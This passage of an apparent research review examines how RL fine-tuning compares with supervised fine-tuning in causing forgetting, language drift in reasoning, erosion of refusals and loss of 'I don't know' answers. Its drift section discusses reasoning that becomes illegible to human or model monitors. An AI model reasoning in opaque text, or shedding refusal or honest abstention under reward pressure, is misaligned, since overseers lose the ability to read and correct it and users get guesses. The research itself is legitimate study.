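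The explanation that Chen and colleagues offer depends on which distribution comes first in a KL divergence. SFT on samples from an ideal policy $\pi^*$ minimizes $D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to anything the ideal policy does. Reinforcement with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalizes it for doing things the ideal policy rarely does. The ideal policy in this case is

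$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. For a reward of 0 or 1, this policy approaches the starting model with its wrong responses removed as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. This is also the distribution behind the oracle labels, so the two groups' explanations are closely related.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to find out when reinforcement learning does not forget more than SFT. It might be expected to forget more because minimizing $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ tends to concentrate a model on one peak, or mode, of the ideal distribution, while SFT tends to spread it over all of them. They simulated an ideal policy as two bell curves, an old mode for prior knowledge and a new mode for the target task, and measured learning and forgetting by how much the trained distribution overlapped each mode.

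The intuition was right when the model was a single bell curve. When overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT-like objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement-like one. With two bell curves, one of which already covered the old mode, the order reversed. The reinforcement-like objective moved the other curve to the new mode and left the one covering the old mode largely unchanged. The SFT-like objective also pulled probability out of the old mode, reducing the overlap by 0.12.

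This makes it plausible that a flexible model can learn a new behavior without giving up an old one. But the simulation is only an analogy for lost skills, because both of its modes belong to one probability distribution. In a language model, an algebra problem and a question about the French Revolution are different prompts, and the probabilities of the responses to each prompt add up to 1 separately. The ideal policy in the simulation also includes the old mode by design, whereas a math reward doesn't depend on answers about history. The simulation is still a useful warning, because training on the reinforcement-like objective also caused some forgetting when the new mode was farther away.

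The researchers also tested how fresh the training data must be. In one version of SFT, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones. This version caused severe forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on knowledge questions, its scores elsewhere dropped by 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 points it lost after SFT on the larger model's responses. By the theorem's reasoning, this version should have been nearly ideal, because discarding the starting model's wrong responses gives the distribution closest to that model.

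A likely reason is that the model learned the particular responses it saw rather than the distribution they came from. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Sampling new correct responses at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented the forgetting. Regenerating the data as the model changes therefore probably protects old skills more than having the model write the data once.

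Two other features of GRPO, its KL penalty and its comparison of responses within a group, mattered less. Without the KL penalty, the results were similar except when Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without the group comparison, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. Their largest loss was 7.7 points, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on instructions, compared with 27.8 under SFT.

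### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO to the size of the updates. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the starting model scored 47.5 percent when asked to reason first, the SFT model 30.6 percent and the GRPO model 48.3 percent.

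They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as

$$R(g) = g^\top F g$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the earlier tasks. Written out, this is the average squared inner product between $g$ and the gradients of correct responses to old prompts. It therefore measures how strongly an update interferes with old tasks, but not whether the interference helps or harms. An RL update multiplies the gradient of a sampled response by its advantage, which multiplies the risk by the advantage squared. If the advantage is the reward minus its average, its square averages to the variance of the reward. Under several technical assumptions, this gives

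$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(g_{RL})\right] = \mathrm{Var}(r)\; R(g_{SFT}) + \text{error}$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The variance is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, so reinforcement would interfere at most a quarter as much per update.

GRPO, as Lai and colleagues used it, does not fit this account. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the squared advantages average 1 and the protective factor disappears. Yet it caused about as little forgetting as RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the standard deviation and with which the model lost 2.1 points. 1–0 Reinforce also lacks the protective factor, because its average squared weight equals the success rate, which approaches 1 as the model improves. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused no more forgetting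 than GRPO.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe the rival explanation as learning from negative examples. Lai and colleagues propose something slightly different, but the same experiment is evidence against both versions. The theorem also compares single updates at the same step size, and a method with smaller updates may need more of them. In the experiments, SFT's learning rate was ten times that of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate. SFT also learned some tasks much better, ending at 62.2 percent on questions about medical images, compared with 41.3 percent for GRPO.

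In some of their experiments, models got worse at old skills after reinforcement fine-tuning. ReMax, another on-policy method, reduced the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5 to 35.4 percent. GRPO without its KL penalty reduced the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, from 86.6 to 74.2 percent. Both drops occurred when the prompt asked the model to reason first. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, ReMax raised the MMLU-Pro score slightly and GRPO without the penalty raised the POPE score by 5.4 points. The models evidently still had the knowledge and perception, but used them less reliably when asked to reason first.

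### Where the KL law fails

The forgetting law relates how much a model changes on new prompts to how much performance it loses on old ones, but this relation cannot hold in general. In the two-weight model of interference, the weight pairs (3, 2) and (3, 3.5) do equally well on the trained prompt, so they diverge equally from the starting model on that prompt (0.86). Yet success on the untrained prompt is 0.62 for one pair and 0.88 for the other. If divergence on trained prompts predicts forgetting in practice, it must be because of how training usually moves the weights.

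Shenfeld and colleagues looked for that reason in the small digit network. They found that updates causing more divergence on the digit task also pointed more directly toward higher error on clothing. This shows that the relationship holds for single steps, but they acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism. They suggest interference between internal representations and limited capacity as possible causes. Limited capacity would make the loss a trade-off, whereas a loss from interference alone could be neglect.

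Chen and colleagues tested the law on 18 runs, which covered two small models, three tasks and three methods (GRPO and two kinds of SFT). The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, giving a straight line an R² of 0.27. A curve would not fit much better, since the rank correlation, calculated from their published figures, is only 0.54. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six.

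Divergence from the starting model predicted lost skills less well when comparing different tasks. Llama 3.2 1B reached a divergence of 70.6 when it learned Countdown through GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere. Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached only 3.0 when it trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, but it lost 14.0 points. Each divergence is estimated from 100 examples, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Divergence summed over whole responses also tends to grow with their length, so its scale may not be comparable between tasks. The model that moved farther also forgot less in the circuit study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues.

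The evidence suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning usually moves a model less far from its starting point than SFT does and usually damages other skills less, but divergence alone doesn't reliably rank methods or tasks by how much forgetting they cause. A developer could use divergence as a warning sign within one kind of run, but would still need to test the old skills directly.

Most of these runs were also short and began with models that could already do part of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through the data in their language-model reinforcement runs, and Chen and colleagues made two. Phan and colleagues have since reported forgetting after prolonged RLVR. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only with SFT, and found the same trade-off between new and old skills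 at each size.

### Losses that averages conceal

General benchmarks can hide the same kind of turnover that Qin and colleagues measured during GRPO. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100 sets of questions to compare nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken before and after a stage of training. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before that stage and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer as the reverse.

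On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are lucky guesses that did not repeat. With $k$ options and average accuracies $a_{pre}$ and $a_{post}$, their estimate of forgetting due to chance is

$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-a_{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{post})$$

The fraction is the share of questions that the earlier model got right by guessing, assuming that it picks each option with equal probability when it does not know the answer. Suppose that the math model scores 70 percent on a four-option exam both before and after training, but 12 percent of the questions changed from right to wrong and another 12 percent from wrong to right. The earlier model guessed an estimated 10 percent of the questions correctly, and the later model gets 30 percent wrong, so chance accounts for about 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, of the questions changing from right to wrong. The remaining 9 percent are estimated to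 be real losses, even though the average score did not change.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team built from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, is an example. On questions about language, such as spotting sarcasm or translation errors, it lost 7.9 percent and gained 9.7 percent after the correction, so the average alone would suggest a small improvement. Across all categories, it lost 5.4 percent and gained 10.3 percent. On math problems with open-ended answers, it lost only 1.1 percent and gained 54.8 percent.

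The largest losses were in a category labeled culture, where QwQ-32B lost 15.7 percent and gained 2.9 percent. This category contains only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge. Harmon and colleagues generally gave the trained model only instructions, but they had to show the base model worked examples because it would otherwise answer in unusable formats. Some of the recorded changes may come from this difference in prompts.

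Sampling luck, which complicated the tests of mastered prompts, could also account for some of the changes. Harmon and colleagues suspect that further training with reinforcement learning barely changed Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, because its math scores hardly improved. Intellect-2 still lost 1.3 percent and gained 1.4 percent. If those changes are mostly noise, noise alone would not explain the 5.4 percent that QwQ-32B lost.

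After the same correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, got 21.4 percent of the questions wrong that its base model had answered correctly, out of about 50 percent that the base model got right. Harmon and colleagues read its responses and attribute much of this loss to a failure to follow the prompt, including passages of random multilingual text. Using a language model to extract the intended answers recovered some of the loss, so a newly wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The user gets an unusable answer in either case, but a developer might fix a formatting failure with much less training than it would take to restore lost knowledge.

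Harmon and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training method and found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, because the models also differ in their starting points, data and amount of training. The closest match is between QwQ-32B and a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, using SFT on R1's responses. The SFT model lost 6.0 percent and gained 10.0 percent, almost the same as QwQ-32B. This is hard to reconcile with a large, general advantage for on-policy training, although QwQ-32B's training may also have included some SFT.

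The breadth of the training data made a clearer difference. Of two SFT models that began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on code reasoning lost 17.7 percent and gained 6.7 percent, while OpenThinker3, trained on a mixture of subjects, lost 8.4 percent and gained 9.7 percent. The math model's training data is as narrow as the code model's. The controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement would protect the math model's other skills better than SFT on outside solutions, but they do not establish how far that protection extends over a long run.

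## Drift in the language of reasoning

Most of the lost skills described so far are used on prompts that training leaves out. The reasoning a model writes before its answer, by contrast, is sampled at every training step, but a check of the final answer does not evaluate it. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing and why, which works only as long as people or other models can follow it.

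### Translation agents with a private language

Researchers encountered this problem before reasoning models existed and called it language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used one neural network to translate French captions into English messages and a second to translate those messages into German. Both networks were first trained on human translations. They then trained the first network by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, using as its reward the log-probability that the second network assigned to the correct German sentence. The second network kept learning from the messages as they changed, and the reward did not require the messages to stay in English.

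They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Further training | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a visual constraint | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a language-model constraint | 25.1 | 27.7 |
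| Both, with both constraints | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Training with the task reward alone improved the German but degraded the English. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating "table" six times. Another pair of networks came to use "punk" to mean "child", although the training data never linked the two words. "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where a human had written "child". The German was still correct because the second network had learned the new meaning.

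The language-model constraint added a reward for messages to which a separate model of English assigned high probability. It mainly restored grammar. In a test on transcribed talks, messages contained "to" in 55 percent of the cases where the human translation did, up from 22 percent. The same figure rose only from 38 to 39 percent for nouns, and it fell from 32 to 21 percent for adjectives. The constraint also produced a surplus of quotation marks, which are common in the text such models train on. The visual constraint rewarded messages that helped another model match the caption to its photograph. Adding it raised the figures to 43 percent for nouns and 33 percent for adjectives.

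The constrained networks kept most of their English and also translated better into German. The networks that drifted could therefore have learned to earn as much reward in English, so their drift was a case of neglect. But the constraints also supplied extra information about captions, which may explain part of the gain in German.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same game with a different training method, and the English drifted again, losing 10.2 points while the German gained 11.3. The paper's remedy is to train a copy of the network on the task for a while, then train the original to imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. A short period of imitation tends to pass on regular patterns and drop irregular ones. Repeating this cycle raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score where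 it started.

A rival method mixed the original translation data into the task training. With a small share of that data, the German score rose 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger shares kept the English intact, but the German score was then 0.9 to 3.6 points below the imitation method's. Much of this trade-off came from the rival method itself. When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation method's cycle and continued with ordinary training, however, the English deteriorated quickly.

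Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, attribute this kind of drift to forgetting, since gradients from the reward change the weights that hold the network's core knowledge of language. They also distinguish structural drift, in which grammar erodes, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as "punk" did. In functional drift, an agent's words no longer match its actions, as when it agrees to one deal and carries out another.

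The translation game uses separate models to write and read the messages, but a reasoning model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and to produce an answer from it. A word in the reasoning could therefore take on a private meaning without a second model having to learn it.

### Distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P_{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

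where $P_{HL}(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to prompt $x$. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the proofs need only assume that it exists and gives every possible text some probability.

Their first theorem concerns any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. To prove that drift can be unlimited, they construct a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. They then blend growing proportions of this model into the starting model. The reward never drops below its starting level, while the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero and the divergence grows without limit. They acknowledge that the reward allows this drift but does not cause it. The construction also moves directly to a distant model, which gradient training would rarely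 do.

The second theorem treats SFT as a sequence of models whose fit to the source of the training examples never gets worse. A model that stopped producing some of what the source produces would fit it worse, so the drift has a finite upper limit. That limit can be very high if people often write things that the source almost never writes. The limit doesn't apply to a model that memorizes a small set of examples, because its fit to the whole source can keep getting worse.

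Drift, under this definition, is different from readability. If half of a model's responses follow the human distribution exactly and the other half are gibberish, its drift is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, because it still gives every human text at least half its usual probability. A model that always writes the same perfectly clear solution to each problem has infinite drift, because it never writes any of the other solutions that people would. The proof of the first theorem would work equally well if the constructed model always wrote the reasoning that people would be most likely to write. The theorem establishes that outcome reward allows a model to abandon most human ways of reasoning, and writing illegible text is one of several ways to do so.

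### Whether readable reasoning costs reward

The third theorem states that for any limit on drift, some higher limit allows more reward. The proof starts from the best model within the limit and blends in a little of a model that is always right. The blend earns more reward, so its drift must exceed the limit. The always-right model has infinite drift because it gives no probability to wrong answers, which people sometimes give. The proof does not depend on how the always-right model reasons.

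This implies little about legibility, because it is also true of a model whose reasoning is fully readable. Suppose that people solve a certain problem 80 percent of the time, and that a model writes exactly the solutions people write, in their words, but produces the correct ones more often and the wrong ones less often. Its drift is 0.04 at 90 percent success, 0.43 at 99 percent, and 0.88 at 99.9 percent, which are the smallest values possible for any model with those success rates. The drift grows without limit as errors disappear, so the theorem holds for this model too, although a person could have written every response.

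Sullivan and Koller reply that the meaning of the reasoning must shift on problems people cannot solve. This assumes that the model keeps writing the reasoning people usually write. If people usually reason wrongly about a problem, a model that solves it has to write something else, but that could be a correct argument in plain English. The theorem does not imply that the legibility of the reasoning has to change.

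Readable reasoning could still reduce reward in practice, both because of length limits, as described earlier, and because training may find a working shorthand long before a clear explanation. The theorem covers neither effect, and Sullivan and Koller say they have not tested it experimentally.

### Small models and a task that is new to them

Their experiments test a narrower hypothesis, that drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior. If the starting model can already do the task, on-policy training can reinforce a solution close to the model's existing behavior, so the language should change little. They took three small base models, pretrained only on general text, and trained them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Because the models are weak, this easy task can stand in for a hard one. They trained each model five times with DAPO, a GRPO variant, and five times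 with SFT on human-written solutions.

The study measured legibility by cutting off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90 percent of its length. Three small instruction-trained models read each fragment without the question and guessed which answer it was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the reasoning, whether or not that answer was correct. The test builds on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), in which a weaker model continues a stronger one's partial reasoning. In a second test, the readers came from the other training runs of the same model with the same method.

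The legibility columns below give the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy. A negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Base model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
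| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The starting scores were low partly because the base models didn't stop after answering. They went on to invent and solve further problems, and the scoring counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right on another 41 percent of problems that were scored as wrong, so much of its improvement came from learning to end its response. The figures for Llama and Gemma were only 6 and 2 percent. Sullivan and Koller conclude that these two models had to find new behavior, and they are also the two whose reasoning became harder to follow.

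Sampling could plausibly cause this drift. At a success rate of 2 percent, about one response in a group of 64 is correct. Nearly all of the positive reinforcement then goes to whatever wording that response happened to use.

The evidence for the hypothesis is still limited, because it comes from one dataset and three models from different families. The effect may also be small. The areas seem to count each tenth of the text as one unit, which would make Llama's −0.28 an average gap of about 3 percentage points. Otherwise, Qwen's 0.39 would require an average gap of more than 40 points, which is unlikely because the early fragments reveal almost nothing. The measure also depends on how soon a text reaches its decisive calculation, so a slow but clear explanation would score worse than a faster one.

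The sample responses in the paper are stilted but readable. In one, a Llama model trained by RLVR refers to a $100 grooming bill as the cost of the dog. In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" and reports the right answer. But an SFT-trained Gemma model also reaches a correct answer after writing "10 - 15 = 5", so garbled steps are not unique to reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller take the last column as a sign that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, which chance in the early samples could cause. If so, a model trained on the same data might be a poor monitor of its sibling's reasoning. But outside readers also found the RLVR text harder to follow than the SFT text, and for both models the gap was larger for outside readers than for sibling runs. The low score among siblings could therefore mean that the text is harder for any reader. SFT runs also have an advantage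 in this test because they all imitate the same solutions and so write alike. A more direct test would compare how well each run continues its own reasoning with how well it continues its siblings' reasoning.

### Free drift or a useful code

Reasoning may become illegible because the reward does not depend on its wording, which then drifts, or because the strange wording helps the model reach correct answers.

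The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's reward covered only correct answers and the required format. Training included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could therefore slow the drift but not keep the model close to its starting language.

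For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. It tested the effect of this reward separately on one small distilled model, with 7 billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward and stayed consistent with it. Math performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse.

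Even that loss of accuracy may come from the way the rewards combine, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a tiny difference in reward. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct, but eight are entirely in the target language and eight are only 99 percent in it. The first eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1, the same as if half the responses had been wrong. This small difference in language would then produce a full-sized update, which could make the model worse at solving problems even if consistency and accuracy do not conflict.

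Other evidence suggests that mixing languages is useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted switches between Chinese and English on MATH500 problems written in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched at least once on 8.8 percent of problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family trained with RLVR, did so on 77.4 percent. A smaller model switched more often in later checkpoints of its reinforcement training. Among its responses to the same problem, those that switched tended to earn more reward, so mixing was not strictly an unrewarded behavior in that run.

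Li and colleagues then blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, so switching languages did not always help. Some switches save tokens. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. Such savings could create a trade-off when length is limited. But it is doubtful that mixing languages counts as drift away from human language, since bilingual people do it too.

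Opaque text has also turned up in leading commercial models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment that the evaluation group METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, including the line "Ear illusions." They also describe a study by Jose (2025), who found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from several frontier models. Removing those passages considerably reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models were using them.

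Both interventions show that a trained model depends on the text it has learned to write, but not that it had to learn to write that way. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to solve problems in two languages, and a model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might have done as well. Deleting a passage also shortens the text and gives the model an input unlike any in its training data, so accuracy could fall even if the passage was meaningless.

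The translation agents show how usefulness and free drift can both explain the same word. Deleting "punk" from a message would have removed the information that the picture showed a child, making the translation worse. The message needed some word there, but "child" would have worked as well, and the choice of "punk" was due to drift. Settling the question for reasoning models would require comparing their reasoning with readable text that carries the same information, which a removal test doesn't do.

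Readable text can also mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer, then tried to identify the important steps from their wording. This worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones. Even if the math model's solutions stayed as clear as before training, a reader could check the written argument but might still not know which steps had produced the answer.

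## Refusal, admitting ignorance and following instructions

Anyone who reads the math model's solutions can see when their language changes, but a change in how it responds to requests for help with a weapon stays hidden until somebody makes one. Refusing, admitting ignorance and following a user's instructions are dispositions, so a model may remain able to do all three but do them less often. Math training doesn't reward refusals and implicitly penalizes admissions of ignorance, while following instructions can conflict with the long reasoning that raises reward.

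### Equal learning and unequal loss of refusal

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether two models that refuse equally often before a round of training still do so afterwards. They continued pretraining a partly pretrained copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on 500 million more tokens, about 1 percent of the amount it had already received. One branch got general web text. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts. Both branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 percent, averaged over three benchmarks. The two were also closely matched on general ability and instruction following.

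The researchers first trained both branches with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of newly sampled responses. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. The pairs favored helpful responses, and if some of them ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, DPO implicitly penalized refusing. This run therefore does not isolate an unrewarded behavior.

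In the reinforcement runs, Lu and colleagues used GRPO to reward both branches only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4 percent in the web branch and 58.7 percent in the safety branch, while refusal fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. In a second experiment, on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, accuracy reached 40.0 and 39.8 percent, and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. The difference in how far refusal fell was consistent across three repetitions for common divisors (10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0) and less so for Countdown (7.7, with a standard deviation of 3.4). The training included a KL penalty toward the SFT model, but only on the arithmetic prompts, and the paper does not give its coefficient.

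The comparison is useful because both branches reached the same accuracy. If the safety branch had learned less arithmetic, its smaller loss of refusals could simply mean that training had changed it less. If gaining arithmetic skill required losing refusals at a fixed rate, two branches with equal gains should have lost about the same amount. But the safety branch, a network of the same size that learned the same task, kept 11 more points of refusal, so most of the web branch's loss was probably due to neglect rather than a necessary trade-off. This is not proof, because the safety branch started from different weights and the experiment did not test whether the web branch could have reached a similar policy from its own starting point.

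The usual tests before training also did not predict the difference. Models that refuse equally often may do so through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used several training methods to teach three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, and found that the method changed which parts of the network produced the refusals.

It is not known how arithmetic training weakens refusal. One possibility is that the SFT models sometimes began an arithmetic answer with an apology or "I cannot". Such an answer would earn a reward of 0, so training would discourage words that also open refusals. Refusing harmful requests would still be unrewarded, but training would implicitly penalize a related habit on the arithmetic prompts.

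It is uncertain how much the loss matters to users. Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method misses refusals worded differently and includes apologies followed by help. A trained classifier agreed with the count on 97 to 99 percent of responses, but the researchers compared the two only on the SFT and DPO models, and arithmetic training may change how a model phrases a refusal. After DPO, the classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' responses were. The safety branch also kept more unnecessary refusals, so some of what the web branch lost was excessive caution. The safety branch's lead in refusals was 13.5 points on safe or borderline prompts that merely look dangerous and 13.2 points on one set of unsafe prompts.

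Both branches had also received only about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. When the researchers started from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, the benefit of the safety text almost disappeared. The web branch then refused about 85 percent of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57 percent in the main experiment. The GRPO results come only from the early checkpoint, so a fully pretrained model might lose much less of its refusal behavior when trained on the same arithmetic.

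### Harmful responses after math and code training

Larger models provide some evidence that refusal can survive RLVR. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. Averaged over all models and prompts, the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 after SFT. The next table gives the results on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

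| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on math | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 9.9% | 15.7% |
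| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On these prompts, the improvement under RLVR came entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized model that gave harmful responses to most of the requests before training. The other four RLVR models became slightly more harmful. The largest increase, 5.8 points, was in the 32-billion-parameter model. It is too large to be chance variation among prompts, but the same model showed no consistent change on the four smaller sets. RLVR therefore did far less damage than SFT on long reasoning written by other models, which fits the earlier comparisons of lost skills. However, the pooled average hides a possible loss of safety in the models that were safer before training.

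Cho and colleagues also argue from theory that RLVR should preserve safety. They suppose that each response follows one of several paths $r$, with a probability of success $g(r)$ and a probability of being safe $s(r)$. The ideal policy under a KL penalty, which has the same form as before, weights each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The average safety of its responses then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

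where the starting model supplies the probabilities for both the covariance and the mean. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

On a harmful request, a math reward would be the same for every path, so the weight $w$ would be constant and the formula would predict no change. But this argument treats each prompt separately, so it ignores interference between prompts, which is the most likely way for math training to affect refusals. The two branches of OLMo-2-1B lost refusals under a reward that, by this reasoning, should not have affected them.

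The two sets of experiments may conflict less than their titles suggest. One counts refusals and the other harmful responses, and a model can stop refusing without giving much harmful help, especially if it has only 1 billion parameters. The models that Cho and colleagues tested were also larger and far more thoroughly pretrained. In both cases, the size of the loss depended heavily on the starting model.

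### Why guessing displaces "I don't know"

The penalty on "I don't know" grows with the chance that a guess succeeds. Suppose the math model's guesses on a hard problem are right 20 percent of the time. In a large group of guesses, a single "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.2, while the guesses have an average advantage of zero.

More generally, if the model abstains with probability $a$ and its guesses succeed with probability $q$, the expected advantages are

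$$A_{abstain} = -(1-a)\,q, \qquad A_{guess} = a\,q$$

Abstaining earns less reward on average than guessing whenever a guess has any chance of being correct. The resulting pressure against abstaining is weak on nearly hopeless problems, but it is stronger in the version of GRPO that divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 64 responses with one correct guess, an abstention has an advantage of −0.016 before the division and −0.13 after it.

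A reward could give partial credit for abstaining. With a credit of 0.3, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing when a guess has less than a 30 percent chance of being right. But this chance can rise with training. If the model now solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, the credit trains it to stop attempting a problem it might soon have learned to solve.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of a reward that gives no credit for admitting ignorance. They told the models to write "I don't know" when they did not know the answer, and counted how often the models did so on unanswerable questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 percent of UMWP, a set of unanswerable math problems. After training on answerable problems only, it abstained on 8 percent.

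They also replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting a key fact or introducing a contradiction. They rewarded only "I don't know" on these problems. The next table compares models trained without and with them. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

| Model | Abstains on UMWP | Abstains on SelfAware | Correct on MATH-500 |
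|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

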